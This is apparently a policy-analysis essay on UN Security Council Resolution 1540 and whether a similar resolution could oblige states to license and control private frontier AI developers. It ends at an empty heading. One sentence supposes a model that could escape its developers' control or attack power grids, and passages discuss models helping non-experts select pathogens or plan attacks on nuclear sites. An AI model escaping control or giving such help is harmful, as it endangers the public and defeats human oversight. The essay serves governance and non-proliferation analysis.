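# UN Security Council Resolution 1540 as a model for making states police private AI developers

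## What Resolution 1540 requires and why it was adopted

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, requires every UN member state to have laws that forbid any person or organisation acting without state authority to make, hold or trade in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also control the materials and equipment used to make these weapons. The resolution is a possible model for artificial intelligence because private companies build many of the most capable AI systems, and the Council could in principle require governments to control those companies in a similar way.

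### The gap in the weapons treaties

Before 2004 the law on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons rested mainly on three treaties: the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. A treaty binds only the states that join it. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a Chatham House briefing (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst 2004), counted about 189 parties to the NPT, 164 to the chemical convention and 151 to the biological one, when the UN had 191 members. India, Israel and Pakistan were outside the NPT, and North Korea had announced that it was leaving.

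Even if every state had joined these treaties, private actors would have remained largely uncovered, because the negotiators had been thinking mostly of governments. Under the NPT, the nuclear powers promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and the other parties promise not to receive them, but the treaty does not bind companies or sects. The chemical convention is a partial exception, since Article VII requires each party to make it a crime for private people to do what the treaty forbids states to do. The biological convention has a similar but less detailed clause. Ahlström concludes in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a legal analysis for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, that the treaties could not deal with private actors, with the possible exception of the chemical convention.

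Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had already shown what such actors could do. It recruited chemists with advanced degrees and carried out ten chemical attacks between 1990 and 1995, according to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024). It made the nerve agents VX and sarin, including kilograms of sarin, which would ordinarily take the resources of a state. In Matsumoto on 27 June 1994, its members heated sarin on a hot plate in the back of a truck and blew the vapour out of the window with a fan. On 20 March 1995, they released sarin in five Tokyo subway cars during the morning rush. Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, in *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* (2020), puts the toll at 8 dead and 140 injured in Matsumoto and 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo. A fourteenth victim of the Tokyo attack died in 2020, according to ABC News's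 *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025).

Between the two attacks, the police came close to stopping the cult. Four months after the Matsumoto attack, a leak contaminated the ground outside Aum's plant, and chemists found a breakdown product of sarin in the soil. Investigators also learned that Aum had bought large amounts of the chemicals used to make sarin, but the police still held back. The National Academies attribute this largely to a law that shielded registered religious groups from investigation, and think the lack of a Japanese law against manufacturing chemical weapons probably contributed too. The Chemical Weapons Convention could not yet have supplied such a law, since it entered into force only in April 1997. Japan has since banned the production and possession of sarin. A ban in 1994 would have given the police a crime to investigate, though the protection for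 religious groups would still have hindered them.

The danger in Abdul Qadeer Khan's case came from private sellers. Khan ran Pakistan's programme for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for bombs, and in the 1970s he built a network of foreign businessmen and experts to import what the programme needed. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) traces how he turned the network to exporting, mainly to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In the late 1990s Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges of an advanced type, each with roughly 100 different components, or about a million parts in all. The finished plant could have produced enough enriched uranium for more than ten weapons a year. Libya also received drawings of nearly all of a nuclear warhead.

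American and British intelligence exposed Khan's network in October 2003, when they had the *BBC China*, a German-registered ship carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya, diverted to Italy. They missed Turkish-made parts on the same ship. Pakistan arrested Khan in February 2004. He confessed and received a conditional pardon. He said he had acted without his government's knowledge, but many experts doubt this. By the time Albright and Hinderstein wrote, Pakistan had prosecuted none of the many people it had detained.

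The network placed its orders in places with capable factories and weak export law, such as Malaysia, and many of the suppliers did not know what they were making. Most of what reached Libya went through Dubai's free trade zone, which had few meaningful controls on shipments. But the network also operated through South Africa and Turkey, both members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal association of about 40 exporting states with shared guidelines. These two countries had export laws but did not implement them adequately. Khan benefited from both missing laws and poorly implemented ones, and a duty to legislate addresses the first problem more easily than the second.

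Neither case led directly to a resolution. According to Ahlström, private actors became part of the international non-proliferation agenda only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Export-control groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group could change their guidelines quickly but had few members, while amending the NPT or the Biological Weapons Convention could have taken years. President George W. Bush asked the Security Council for a resolution in September 2003, shortly before the seizure of the *BBC China*, and the Council adopted one after seven months of negotiation.

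### The Security Council, Chapter VII and the veto

Five of the Council's fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, in which all UN members sit, elects the other ten for two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes to pass, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, according to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*.

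The Council's power over states comes from the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty. Under Article 25, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Chapter VII applies once the Council finds, under Article 39, that a threat to the peace exists. Article 41 then allows measures short of armed force, such as economic sanctions, and Article 42 allows military action. Under Article 103, duties under the Charter prevail over duties under any other treaty. A Chapter VII decision therefore binds even states that never joined the weapons treaties, and it does so at once, without ratification.

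To use its Chapter VII powers in 2004, the Council opened Resolution 1540 by affirming that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security. It named no country or incident. Before 2001, the Council had used Chapter VII against particular conflicts or conduct. In Resolution 1373, adopted after the September 2001 attacks to combat terrorism, and then in Resolution 1540, it set general and lasting rules for all states. Lawyers call this Council legislation, and some states and scholars dispute the Council's authority to do this.

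Some governments also feared that a resolution under Chapter VII could be used to justify war. Pakistan raised this concern at an open Council meeting on 22 April 2004. The British delegate replied that the draft did not authorise enforcement action against anyone and that any such action would need a new Council decision. The American delegate gave a similar assurance. The final text contains none of the phrases the Council normally uses to authorise force.

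### The operative paragraphs

The legal force of each numbered, or operative, paragraph of a UN Security Council resolution depends on its verb. States have a legal duty to do what the Council "decides" they shall do, while "calls upon" and "invites" introduce recommendations. The main duties of states under *Resolution 1540* (2004) are in its first three operative paragraphs.

In paragraph 1 the Council decides that states must not give any support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use the weapons or their means of delivery. Means of delivery are missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to carry the weapons. A footnote defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities the resolution covers. The definition does not depend on motive, so it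 covers smugglers seeking profit as well as terrorists. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read it as wide enough to cover ordinary businesses, such as a company that transports chemical weapons without government authorisation.

Paragraph 2 requires states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from any of the activities listed in paragraph 1, a duty that Japan's law would have failed in 1994. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and finance. The phrase "in particular for terrorist purposes" stresses terrorism without limiting the ban to it. In most countries parliament has to act to adopt such laws, and some governments objected that the Council was committing their legislatures in advance.

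Paragraph 3 demands the most work. States must establish domestic controls over the weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials", and the Council lists what that involves:

- accounting for the items and securing them in production, use, storage and transport;
- physical protection;
- border controls and policing against illicit trafficking and brokering;
- controls on exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, on the financing and transport behind them, and on end users, with criminal or civil penalties for violations.

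These controls apply to whoever holds the items, including government bodies and licensed industry. Related materials are materials, equipment and technology that could serve to design, develop, produce or use the weapons or their means of delivery, and that appear in "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or on national control lists. The Council did not identify these treaties, arrangements or lists. It also did not explain what makes a law or control "appropriate" and "effective", so each state largely judges for itself whether its own laws and controls qualify, as Ahlström points out.

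In paragraph 4 the Council "decides" to set up the 1540 Committee, made up of all Council members, to report to it on how states carry out the resolution. It only "calls upon" states to send the Committee a first report within six months on what they have done or intend to do. Since "decides" creates a duty and "calls upon" makes a request, states must pass the laws but are only asked to report on them, and many missed the deadline.

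Under paragraph 5, nothing in the resolution shall conflict with or alter the rights and obligations of parties to the three weapons treaties. The Council included this paragraph because Article 103 would otherwise have allowed the resolution to override those treaties. The paragraph also preserves the responsibilities of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

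Paragraph 6 deals with control lists, which customs officers and exporters use to check which goods need a licence. The Council recognises their usefulness and calls upon states to draw them up "when necessary". This weak wording is odd, because export controls under paragraph 3 are hard to run without a list. Pakistan had objected that lists written by closed export-control groups could not automatically bind non-members. In paragraph 7 the Council accepts that some states lack the laws, experience or money to comply, and invites, but does not require, states able to help to respond to specific requests.

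The remaining paragraphs are weaker still. The Council calls upon states to strengthen the weapons treaties, to inform industry and the public of their obligations, and to cooperate against trafficking within existing international law. It says in paragraph 11 that it will monitor progress closely and take further decisions if necessary, but it sets no penalty for a state that does nothing.

### How long the mandate runs

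The duties in paragraphs 1 to 3 have no end date, but the 1540 Committee's mandate expires unless the Council renews it. The Council first set the mandate at no more than two years. In April 2006 it extended the mandate to April 2008 with Resolution 1673, and acknowledged that full implementation was a "long term task". Renewals in 2008 and 2011 extended the mandate to April 2021. In the 2011 renewal, Resolution 1977, the Council also formalised a Group of Experts to support the Committee.

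The Council then briefly extended the Committee's mandate twice, first until 28 February 2022 and then until 30 November 2022, according to *S/RES/2572* and *S/RES/2622* from the monitoring organisation Security Council Report. On 30 November 2022 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2663, which keeps the Committee and its experts in place until 30 November 2032. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022), the Committee must complete a comprehensive review before December 2027 and another before the mandate next comes up for renewal.

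### From weapons to AI

Applying this design to AI means controlling different things, held by different actors. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Training sets the model weights, the many billions of numbers that make up the finished model, and whoever has them can copy, run and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer lets anyone download. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used in training, and is counted in FLOP, with one FLOP being one operation. A government can find the buildings full of specialised chips needed for compute on the largest scale, but weights are a computer file that a thief can copy without removing the original. Albright and Hinderstein had a similar worry about the Khan network's digital centrifuge designs,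 which were so easy to copy and hide that they might become the core of another network.

Proposals for international control of AI have mostly relied on treaties and inspectors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, with their inspection agencies, as the strongest precedents for enforceable rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines national regulation with an international AI agency, an agreement on chips and a joint project among US allies. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that the General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, adopted in March 2024, is not binding and only encourages companies to obey the law. Four Security Council members issued a joint statement on AI and international security on 31 December 2025, but it took no position on how to govern the technology,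 according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

In a hypothetical AI resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 (2004), the Council would find that dangerous AI in private hands threatens international peace. It would then decide under Chapter VII that every state must control the developers within its jurisdiction through its own laws, licences and penalties. Frontier developers would answer to their governments, which would answer to the Council.

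## Whether the existing resolution already covers AI developers

Resolution 1540 applies to AI to the extent that AI helps someone make, obtain or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, but it does not cover AI developers as such. The text, which the Council adopted in 2004, does not mention AI, software or algorithms, as Nicolini notes in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*. Its requirements for a state with AI companies on its territory therefore depend on how broadly three terms apply, which the Council defined in a footnote: non-state actor, related materials and means of delivery.

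### Non-state actors and lawful authority

Under Resolution 1540, a person or company is a non-state actor only when it acts without the lawful authority of any state "in conducting activities which come within the scope ...". A company can therefore be a non-state actor in one part of its business and not in another. Most of what AI developers do, such as training a model to write software, has nothing to do with the listed weapons, so the definition does not apply to that work.

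If an activity falls within the resolution, whether the developer counts as a non-state actor depends on the meaning of "lawful authority", which the Council left undefined. The phrase could mean acting on a state's behalf, as soldiers and contractors do, or having a state's permission, such as a licence. It cannot mean merely not breaking the law, because private makers of chemical weapons would then not count as non-state actors in a country with no law against them, and the Council adopted the resolution to close that gap. Ahlström takes the phrase to mean that a state has legally authorised the activity, which fits Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst's example of a company that ships chemical weapons without the necessary permit.

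If the test is government permission, a laboratory that grows anthrax under a government licence to test vaccines is not a non-state actor when it does that work. The ban in paragraph 2 therefore does not apply to it, but the controls in paragraph 3 do. *Third issue of 1540 Compass* (2024), from the UN's crime research institute, UNICRI, lists licensing and checks on the reliability of staff among the ways to meet paragraph 3's requirements. The government wants the laboratory to keep working, but with its stocks counted and secured. Most governments would want much the same of a frontier developer. An AI resolution would therefore rely mainly on controls like those in paragraph 3, and would need a ban like the one in paragraph 2 only for people who train dangerous models without a licence or deal in stolen weights.

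Most countries don't require a licence to train a model. If an AI resolution copied Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor, a frontier developer in one of those countries would lack any state's authority for its main activity. It would therefore count as a non-state actor from the day the Council adopted the resolution until its government set up a licensing system. The definition also excludes anyone acting under the lawful authority of "any State", so one lax government could license a developer and no other country would be obliged to ban that developer's work. This loophole matters little for biological weapons, because most governments have promised by treaty not to make them and cannot lawfully authorise a company to do so, but no treaty forbids training dangerous AI. The drafters could close the loophole by requiring authority from the state where the developer operates.

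### Related materials and means of delivery

The controls in paragraph 3 extend to technology through the definition of "related materials", which requires that an item be usable for the weapons or their delivery and that a treaty, arrangement or control list cover it. A capable AI model may well meet the first condition, but it usually does not meet the second. Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that AI itself does not generally appear on control lists, but becomes controlled when someone combines it with a listed item. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, controls information needed to develop, produce or use anything on its lists. An engineer who writes software to detect faults in equipment for making controlled materials may be transferring controlled technology, even though the same technique has ordinary civilian uses.

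Nicolini goes further and argues that AI cannot be a related material, because governments have always understood the term to mean things like precursor chemicals, toxins and specialised equipment. The wording does not support this, because the Council included "technology" in the definition. By April 2006, according to Ahlström, 38 states also already controlled intangible transfers, in which no goods cross a border. Punzi (2024) argues in *New technologies and AI* that the resolution seems to leave out dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, because its provisions concern things made specifically to spread the weapons. That is true of means of delivery, but related materials need only be things that "could be used" for weapons, and Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read the term as including dual-use goods.

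A government that put certain model weights on its national control list could make them "related materials" under the resolution, at least for itself. It is unclear whether other states would then have to control them too, because the Council did not specify whose lists count.

Advanced chips come closer to meeting the definition today. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says a non-proliferation regime for AI chips began with the export controls of October 2022. These chips are on a national control list and could run the simulations used in weapons design, so they arguably satisfy both parts of the definition. But controls on shipping chips do not stop anyone from renting them. Kim points out that cloud computing services offer the latest AI chips and development tools to customers who import no hardware.

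Paragraph 3 arguably also covers unlisted models. It requires states to establish controls to prevent the spread of the weapons, "including" by controlling related materials. If related materials are only one example, a state that lets people learn from an unlisted model how to make a pathogen may be failing in a wider duty. But the detailed duties that follow all concern "such items", which most naturally means the weapons, their means of delivery and related materials. Each state also judges for itself which measures are appropriate. A government could defend the wider reading when it regulates its own companies, but it would struggle to hold another government to it.

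Whether the resolution's definition of means of delivery covers AI depends on the terms "unmanned systems" and "specially designed". Punzi thinks an AI system qualifies if it is autonomous and was designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nicolini replies that AI only improves the system that carries or disperses the weapon. The disagreement has little practical effect, because a drone modified to spray a toxin is a means of delivery whether a person or a program steers it, and a chatbot is not one even if it gives dangerous advice. Early drafts of the resolution referred to means of delivery "intended" for such use, and according to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst the final wording, "specially designed", protects legitimate work on missiles and drones. That wording also excludes general-purpose AI, even when the buyer intends to misuse it.

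Nicolini's main example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. UN investigators reported in 2021 that one may have selected and attacked targets in Libya in 2020 without human intervention, a finding that remains contested. Nicolini attributes its use to militias and concludes that the resolution has a gap. The gap exists, but it has little to do with autonomy, because the resolution does not cover conventional weapons, autonomous or not.

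### A terrorist group with a chatbot

A terrorist group that asks a commercial chatbot to help it choose, grow and spread a pathogen is a non-state actor trying to develop a biological weapon. Paragraph 2 obliges every state to make that a crime, whether the group learns from a chatbot, a textbook or a recruited biologist.

The position of the company that runs the chatbot is less certain. States must also prohibit non-state actors from assisting in such a project, but the Council did not say what a helper has to know. Criminal law usually requires some knowledge or intent, and a company with millions of users will rarely know that one of them is planning an attack. If the police warned the company about an account and it kept answering, a prosecutor would have a real case. But paragraph 2 does not require states to make the company test its model or look for dangerous users. Those are preventive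 controls like the ones in paragraph 3, whose detailed duties apply only if the model or its answers count as related materials. An answer containing controlled technical information might count, but control lists usually exempt information that is already public, and much of a chatbot's help may be of that kind.

*Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) recounts that when OpenAI examined GPT-4 in 2023, it found that the main risk was the model's ability to find public but obscure information and compile it in a form a non-expert could understand, which shortened the research. Pan and Cheng also cite tests in which language models helped non-experts quickly identify which pathogens would suit an attack. Late in 2023, according to Punzi, OpenAI still rated the risk of its models helping to create such weapons as low, about the same as that of a search engine. Those models are several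 generations old, so the rating is a poor guide to the models of 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) cites a paper by Brent and McKelvey, who were arguing by June 2025 that the models of the time increased the risk of biological weapons.

Case Lackner and Kara write about nuclear theft and sabotage, reporting on meetings and consultations between nuclear security experts and AI developers in the second half of 2025, funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A terrorist group might be able to build a crude nuclear device from public information, but it would first need the nuclear material, which states mostly keep under armed guard. The experts thought AI would help chiefly in choosing a target and planning the attack. A model could combine licence applications, environmental assessments, court records and satellite images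 to work out a site's layout, and might fill in passages that officials had blacked out. It would help less in the attack itself, since at the most dangerous sites someone would probably still have to get inside. Some experts doubted that the newest models add much, because older software can also sift large amounts of data. All of these findings are based on expert judgement, not experiments.

Paragraph 3 already partly addresses the nuclear risk from AI, though it doesn't mention AI. It requires states to maintain "effective" physical protection, and a fence and a guard post that were effective in 2004 may no longer be as attackers plan better. Guarding the material gives less protection against biological weapons because a group can grow a pathogen from a small sample, so knowledge and controls on the AI models that supply it matter more.

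### A company that releases an open-weight model

If a company publishes the weights of a model that gives expert help with biological weapons, anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware, where nobody can detect misuse or enforce safety limits. Pan and Cheng illustrate this problem with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose powerful open model is cheap to run.

Paragraph 2 is a poor fit because the company has made no weapon and has helped nobody in particular. Its conduct is more like publishing a manual than joining a plot. A state could pass a law that treats reckless release as assistance, but paragraph 2 does not clearly require one.

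Paragraph 3 fits better, provided the weights are on a control list. The state would then have to make sure the company secured them, control their export and check who received them. A free download makes the weights available in every country at once, with no identifiable recipient to check, so in practice export control would mean forbidding the release. If the weights are not listed, some states could use what Ahlström calls catch-all controls, which cover unlisted goods and technologies. But these normally apply when an exporter knows or suspects that a particular customer is working on weapons, and a public release has no particular customer. Most governments would probably conclude that the resolution does not oblige them to act.

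A government that did want to act would have to do so before the weights were released, because it could not recall them afterwards. It also could not rely on the company's stated purpose for the model, because users can adapt a finished model with a little more training. Kim gives the example of a surveillance model trained on daylight colour images, which researchers adapted to detect people at night using a set of infrared images, without needing the original training data. Such retraining also takes less storage and computing power than building a model from scratch. The government would therefore have to judge the model by what a skilled user could turn it into, against a threshold of danger it had already set.

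### A company whose model is dangerous for other reasons

Neither paragraph covers a model that could escape its developers' control or shut down power grids but is useless for making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The company that trains it is not helping anyone obtain or use those weapons, and the model's weights are not "related materials", even if a state puts them on a control list, because they cannot be used for such weapons.

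Punzi discusses the idea that generative AI could itself become a weapon of mass destruction by spreading propaganda and undermining democracy. The operative paragraphs of Resolution 1540 name only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so they provide no basis for this idea.

In practice, a general-purpose model capable of attacking power grids may also be good at biology, and controls adopted because of its biology would then cover it. But a developer could escape those controls by removing biology and chemistry from the training data, and the model's other dangers would remain. Human rights law does not generally bind companies directly, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life obliges states to take precautions against AI that threatens life, whether public bodies or private companies design it. That duty would cover the model that can attack power grids,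 even without the biology and chemistry data. However, it is much vaguer than paragraph 3, because governments would have to work out for themselves what to license, guard or inspect.

### Developers that work for governments

A company that trains a model under a defence contract is acting with its government's authority, so it is not a non-state actor in that work. It may be a non-state actor when it sells a similar model to the public. An employee who copies the contract model's weights for a smuggler acts without that authority. It can be hard to establish whether someone had a state's authority, as Khan's disputed claim to have acted without Pakistan's knowledge shows. A government that wanted its AI to reach a particular buyer could likewise blame a contractor for the transfer.

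The ban in paragraph 2 does not cover governments' own projects, but the controls in paragraph 3 do. A government laboratory has to account for its dangerous materials and secure them, but the resolution does not require it to stop working with them. The NPT and the chemical and biological weapons conventions limit what states themselves may do with the weapons the resolution covers. AI has no equivalent treaties. An AI resolution on the same pattern would require a government to license and inspect a private developer, but the government could still build the same model itself or bring the developer's work under a government contract.

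This is a serious weakness for models that are dangerous no matter who trains them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, avoids it by requiring governments not to develop superintelligence themselves and to prevent its development within their jurisdictions. But a treaty binds only the states that join, so the draft has to deal with the others by denying them access and treating a superintelligence built outside the agreement as a danger comparable to nuclear war.

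### Proposals to bring AI within the resolution

The Council has acknowledged new technology without changing its definitions. Resolution 2663 calls on states to "take into account" how advances in science and technology affect the way they implement Resolution 1540, and repeats that the 1540 Committee should take note of these advances, as the Arms Control Association reports in *UN Security Council Extends 1540 Committee*. Punzi finds similar passages in Resolution 2325 of 2016. When the Council adopted Resolution 2663, India's delegate said that emerging technologies were giving greater access to weapons and welcomed the attention to these technologies, according to the United Nations. Norway and Ireland also raised advances in science. But the call on states is only a recommendation, so a government can cite Resolution 2663 if it adds an AI model to its control list, but breaks no new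 rule if it does nothing about AI.

Pan and Cheng want states to affirm, in the 1540 Committee and elsewhere, that the existing mandate covers the risk of AI helping non-state actors obtain these weapons. This would require no amendment and, if enough states did so, would strengthen the wider reading of paragraph 3. Russia's resistance to new topics in the Committee is an obstacle. Pan and Cheng also propose taxing AI developers and their customers according to how much each product could contribute to such weapons, with credits for companies that build or finance tools against proliferation. The tax would give developers a reason to add safeguards or restrict access even where no control list covers their models.

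Punzi would expand the resolution to explicitly cover AI's influence on the development and spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and add guidelines for implementing the new provisions. This would settle most of the doubt about whether the resolution covers open-weight models. It would not affect models that are dangerous for reasons unrelated to these weapons.

Kim is more cautious, and proposes no amendment. Officials who license exports weigh the item itself, its destination, its declared use and its end user. AI makes most of these less informative. Retraining can change the use, and software sent through the cloud may have no meaningful physical destination. The item is also hard to describe. In 2020 the United States placed controls on certain software for analysing satellite and aerial images, and one criterion was that the software used a deep convolutional neural network,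 a technique for classifying images. Companies, including ride-hailing services, objected that this criterion merely described a widely used technique.

Governments disagree about which end users are dangerous, beyond the best-known terrorist groups. If a foreign ministry has a strong say in licensing, it may refuse a buyer because of rivalry with the buyer's country, and that country will see the refusal as directed at itself. Kim fears that Resolution 1540 could shift from controlling non-state actors to serving competition between states, and asks governments to agree first on how to tell the two apart. The same problem would arise under an AI resolution wherever a developer has close ties to its government.

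Nicolini proposes either amending Resolution 1540 or adopting a new resolution on emerging technologies. The amended resolution would cover AI-enabled weapons and AI tools for cyberattacks, and states would report on private AI development that affects national security. Nicolini expects amending to avoid the political complications of drafting a new text. It may not avoid many of them, because the Council can amend a resolution only by adopting another one, which also needs nine votes and no veto.

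The new resolution Nicolini describes would require states to control access to cloud computing for AI training and set up international oversight of private AI development. It is the closest of these proposals to an AI resolution, although Nicolini is concerned with AI in weapons, not frontier models in general.

Few writers on frontier AI, if any, have named Resolution 1540 as a model for regulating developers. They usually turn to the treaties, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* does. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes securing chips and model weights to keep advanced AI from rogue actors. It credits the NPT with uniting the great powers to keep fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, away from terrorists. Resolution 1540 would have been the better precedent, since the NPT does not require states to police private people. The Stimson Center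 has drawn on the resolution for another digital problem, how to oversee states' implementation of agreed cybersecurity rules.

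## The Security Council's power to legislate for all states

The Security Council could probably adopt a similar resolution on AI without breaching the UN Charter. Under the Charter, the Council judges what threatens the peace, and lawyers dispute whether any court can overrule that judgement. Governments might still reject it. Many objected when the Council made general rules about weapons in Resolution 1540 in 2004, and some of their objections would be stronger for AI, because no treaty bans it.

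### The legal basis in the Charter

Under Article 24, UN members give the Council primary responsibility for peace and agree that it acts on their behalf. They did this so that the UN could act promptly, as Ahlström explains, and on condition that the Council follow the UN's purposes and principles. To make a rule for every state, the Council must then rely on Articles 39, 41 and 25 in turn.

Article 39 requires the Council to find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The General Assembly defined aggression in 1974, but nobody has defined a threat to the peace, so the Council has wide discretion. Some lawyers, including Matthew Happold, think the threat must lie in a specific situation, such as a war or one country's weapons programme. Ahlström replies that this limit comes from the Council's past practice, not from the wording of Article 39.

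Article 41 lists measures short of armed force only as examples. In 1995 the appeals judges of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia relied on this to reject Duško Tadić's argument that the Council had no power to create the court that was trying him. Ahlström takes the ruling as support for general rules too. This reading stretches the ruling somewhat, because the Council had set up the tribunal to deal with the wars in one region, and telling every parliament to pass a law is a much bigger step.

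Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". This phrase can be read to mean that they must obey only lawful decisions. Some lawyers reject that reading because it would let each government decide for itself which decisions were lawful.

Licensing companies is normally a domestic matter, and Article 2(7) stops the UN from intervening in such matters. But it exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so a government could not easily invoke it against an AI resolution.

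Some scholars also object that the Council can disarm a particular country, as it did Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, but cannot regulate weapons in general. They rely on Articles 11 and 26 of the UN Charter, which give the General Assembly and the Council only an advisory role in regulating states' armaments, and on the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling that states are bound only by the arms limits they have accepted. This argument would mostly not apply to an AI resolution aimed at commercial developers, unless the Council described AI models as weapons.

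Ahlström concludes that nothing in the Charter makes Resolution 1540 clearly unlawful. Daniel Joyner, a specialist in non-proliferation law, argued in 2007 that the Council had exceeded its powers. Wang (2025), in *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council*, denies that the Council has acquired a power to legislate and regards these resolutions as a misuse of its existing powers, but thinks they still bind states.

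### From Resolution 1373 to Resolution 1540

During the 1990s the Council took on new tasks, such as administering territories, drawing borders and setting up war crimes tribunals. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, points out that each of these still concerned a particular conflict. Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, was not tied to one. It required every state to criminalize funding terrorism, freeze the assets of people involved in terrorism, deny them safe haven and punish terrorist acts as serious crimes. These duties have no end date. Many of the rules on financing came from a 1999 treaty that was not yet in force, so the Council imposed them on states that had never ratified it.

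In his 2002 article on the resolution, *The Security Council Starts Legislating*, the former UN lawyer Paul Szasz thought the new power would be useful if the Council exercised it with care. Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, quotes a stronger claim, that the Council had in effect replaced the ordinary process of making international law. He calls such statements revolutionary because lawyers had long agreed that the world has no legislature.

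Marschik thinks Resolution 1373 alone could have passed for an aberration, but the Council adopted Resolution 1540 less than three years later. Some governments approved of the connection between the two. In the open debate on the draft of Resolution 1540, recorded in the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), Angola's delegate described Resolution 1373 as unprecedented legislation for all states and welcomed the new draft as in line with it. Spain also saw the draft as a continuation.

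Resolution 1540 went further than Resolution 1373, which the Council had adopted in response to an attack that had just happened. Resolution 1540 was meant to prevent attacks that might never happen, and it also affected a great deal of lawful work. South Africa's delegate warned that controls on dual-use materials might affect hospitals, universities, veterinary clinics and agricultural research centres. An AI resolution would resemble Resolution 1540 in both respects, since it would regulate legitimate companies to prevent a future disaster.

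The Council has made other general rules since Resolution 1540, mostly about terrorism. Resolution 2178 (2014) requires states to prosecute people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups, and Resolution 2396 (2017) requires them to collect data on airline passengers. But Wang finds that the Council has largely avoided legislating over the past decade, having learned from the reaction to Resolution 1540.

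### The objections of April 2004

More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak in the open debate on 22 April 2004. According to Ahlström, most delegations that spoke agreed with the draft's aim, but most also had reservations about the Council making general law.

Their main complaint was that the Council was binding states without their consent. A state can normally refuse to sign a treaty, and it can avoid a new rule of customary law, which grows out of states' practice, by objecting persistently while the rule is forming. It can do neither when the Council legislates. Indonesia argued that states can take on legal obligations only voluntarily, and Cuba that they must do so by signing and ratifying treaties. Iran said the Charter did not make the Council a global legislature. India said it would not accept outside rules on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction if they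 conflicted with its constitutional procedures or national interests. José Alvarez, an American international lawyer, had similarly written in 2003 that Council legislation bypasses the multilateral treaty, the main instrument by which states act in their common interest.

Delegates also disliked how few governments had written the text. Pakistan said the five permanent members had negotiated it among themselves for five months. At the afternoon session, Nepal's delegate urged the Security Council not to act as if it were the world's legislature, government and court. Brazil wanted paragraph 2 reworded to respect the independence of national congresses.

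The Philippines' delegate opened the debate by saying that his country produced no weapons of mass destruction, yet would have the same obligations as countries that did. This complaint would apply to AI with more force, because most states at least had laboratories, chemical plants or ports where Resolution 1540 mattered, but very few have a frontier developer. Under an AI resolution, most parliaments would be licensing an industry that their countries lack. The burden would be smaller if the duty began only when a developer or a large data centre appeared on a state's territory, but companies could then move to a country that had not yet passed a law.

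Some states also objected to the permanent members' own weapons. Pakistan called the Council an unsuitable body to oversee non-proliferation or disarmament, because five of its members kept nuclear weapons and could veto any action. Iran dismissed the draft's reference to disarmament as cosmetic. After the vote, the British delegate insisted that the duties applied equally to permanent members, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004). This was true, but it only partly answered the complaint, because Britain could keep its warheads while controlling its companies and guarding its nuclear material like every other state. An AI resolution on the same pattern would invite the same complaint, since the United States and China could go on building models for their armed forces.

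Mexico's objection applies most closely to AI. Its delegate worried that the resolution would set a precedent for "other new issues on the world agenda". If the Council could legislate about privately held weapons because treaties left a gap, it could do the same for any technology that a majority of its members and all five permanent members considered dangerous enough.

### How the sponsors replied

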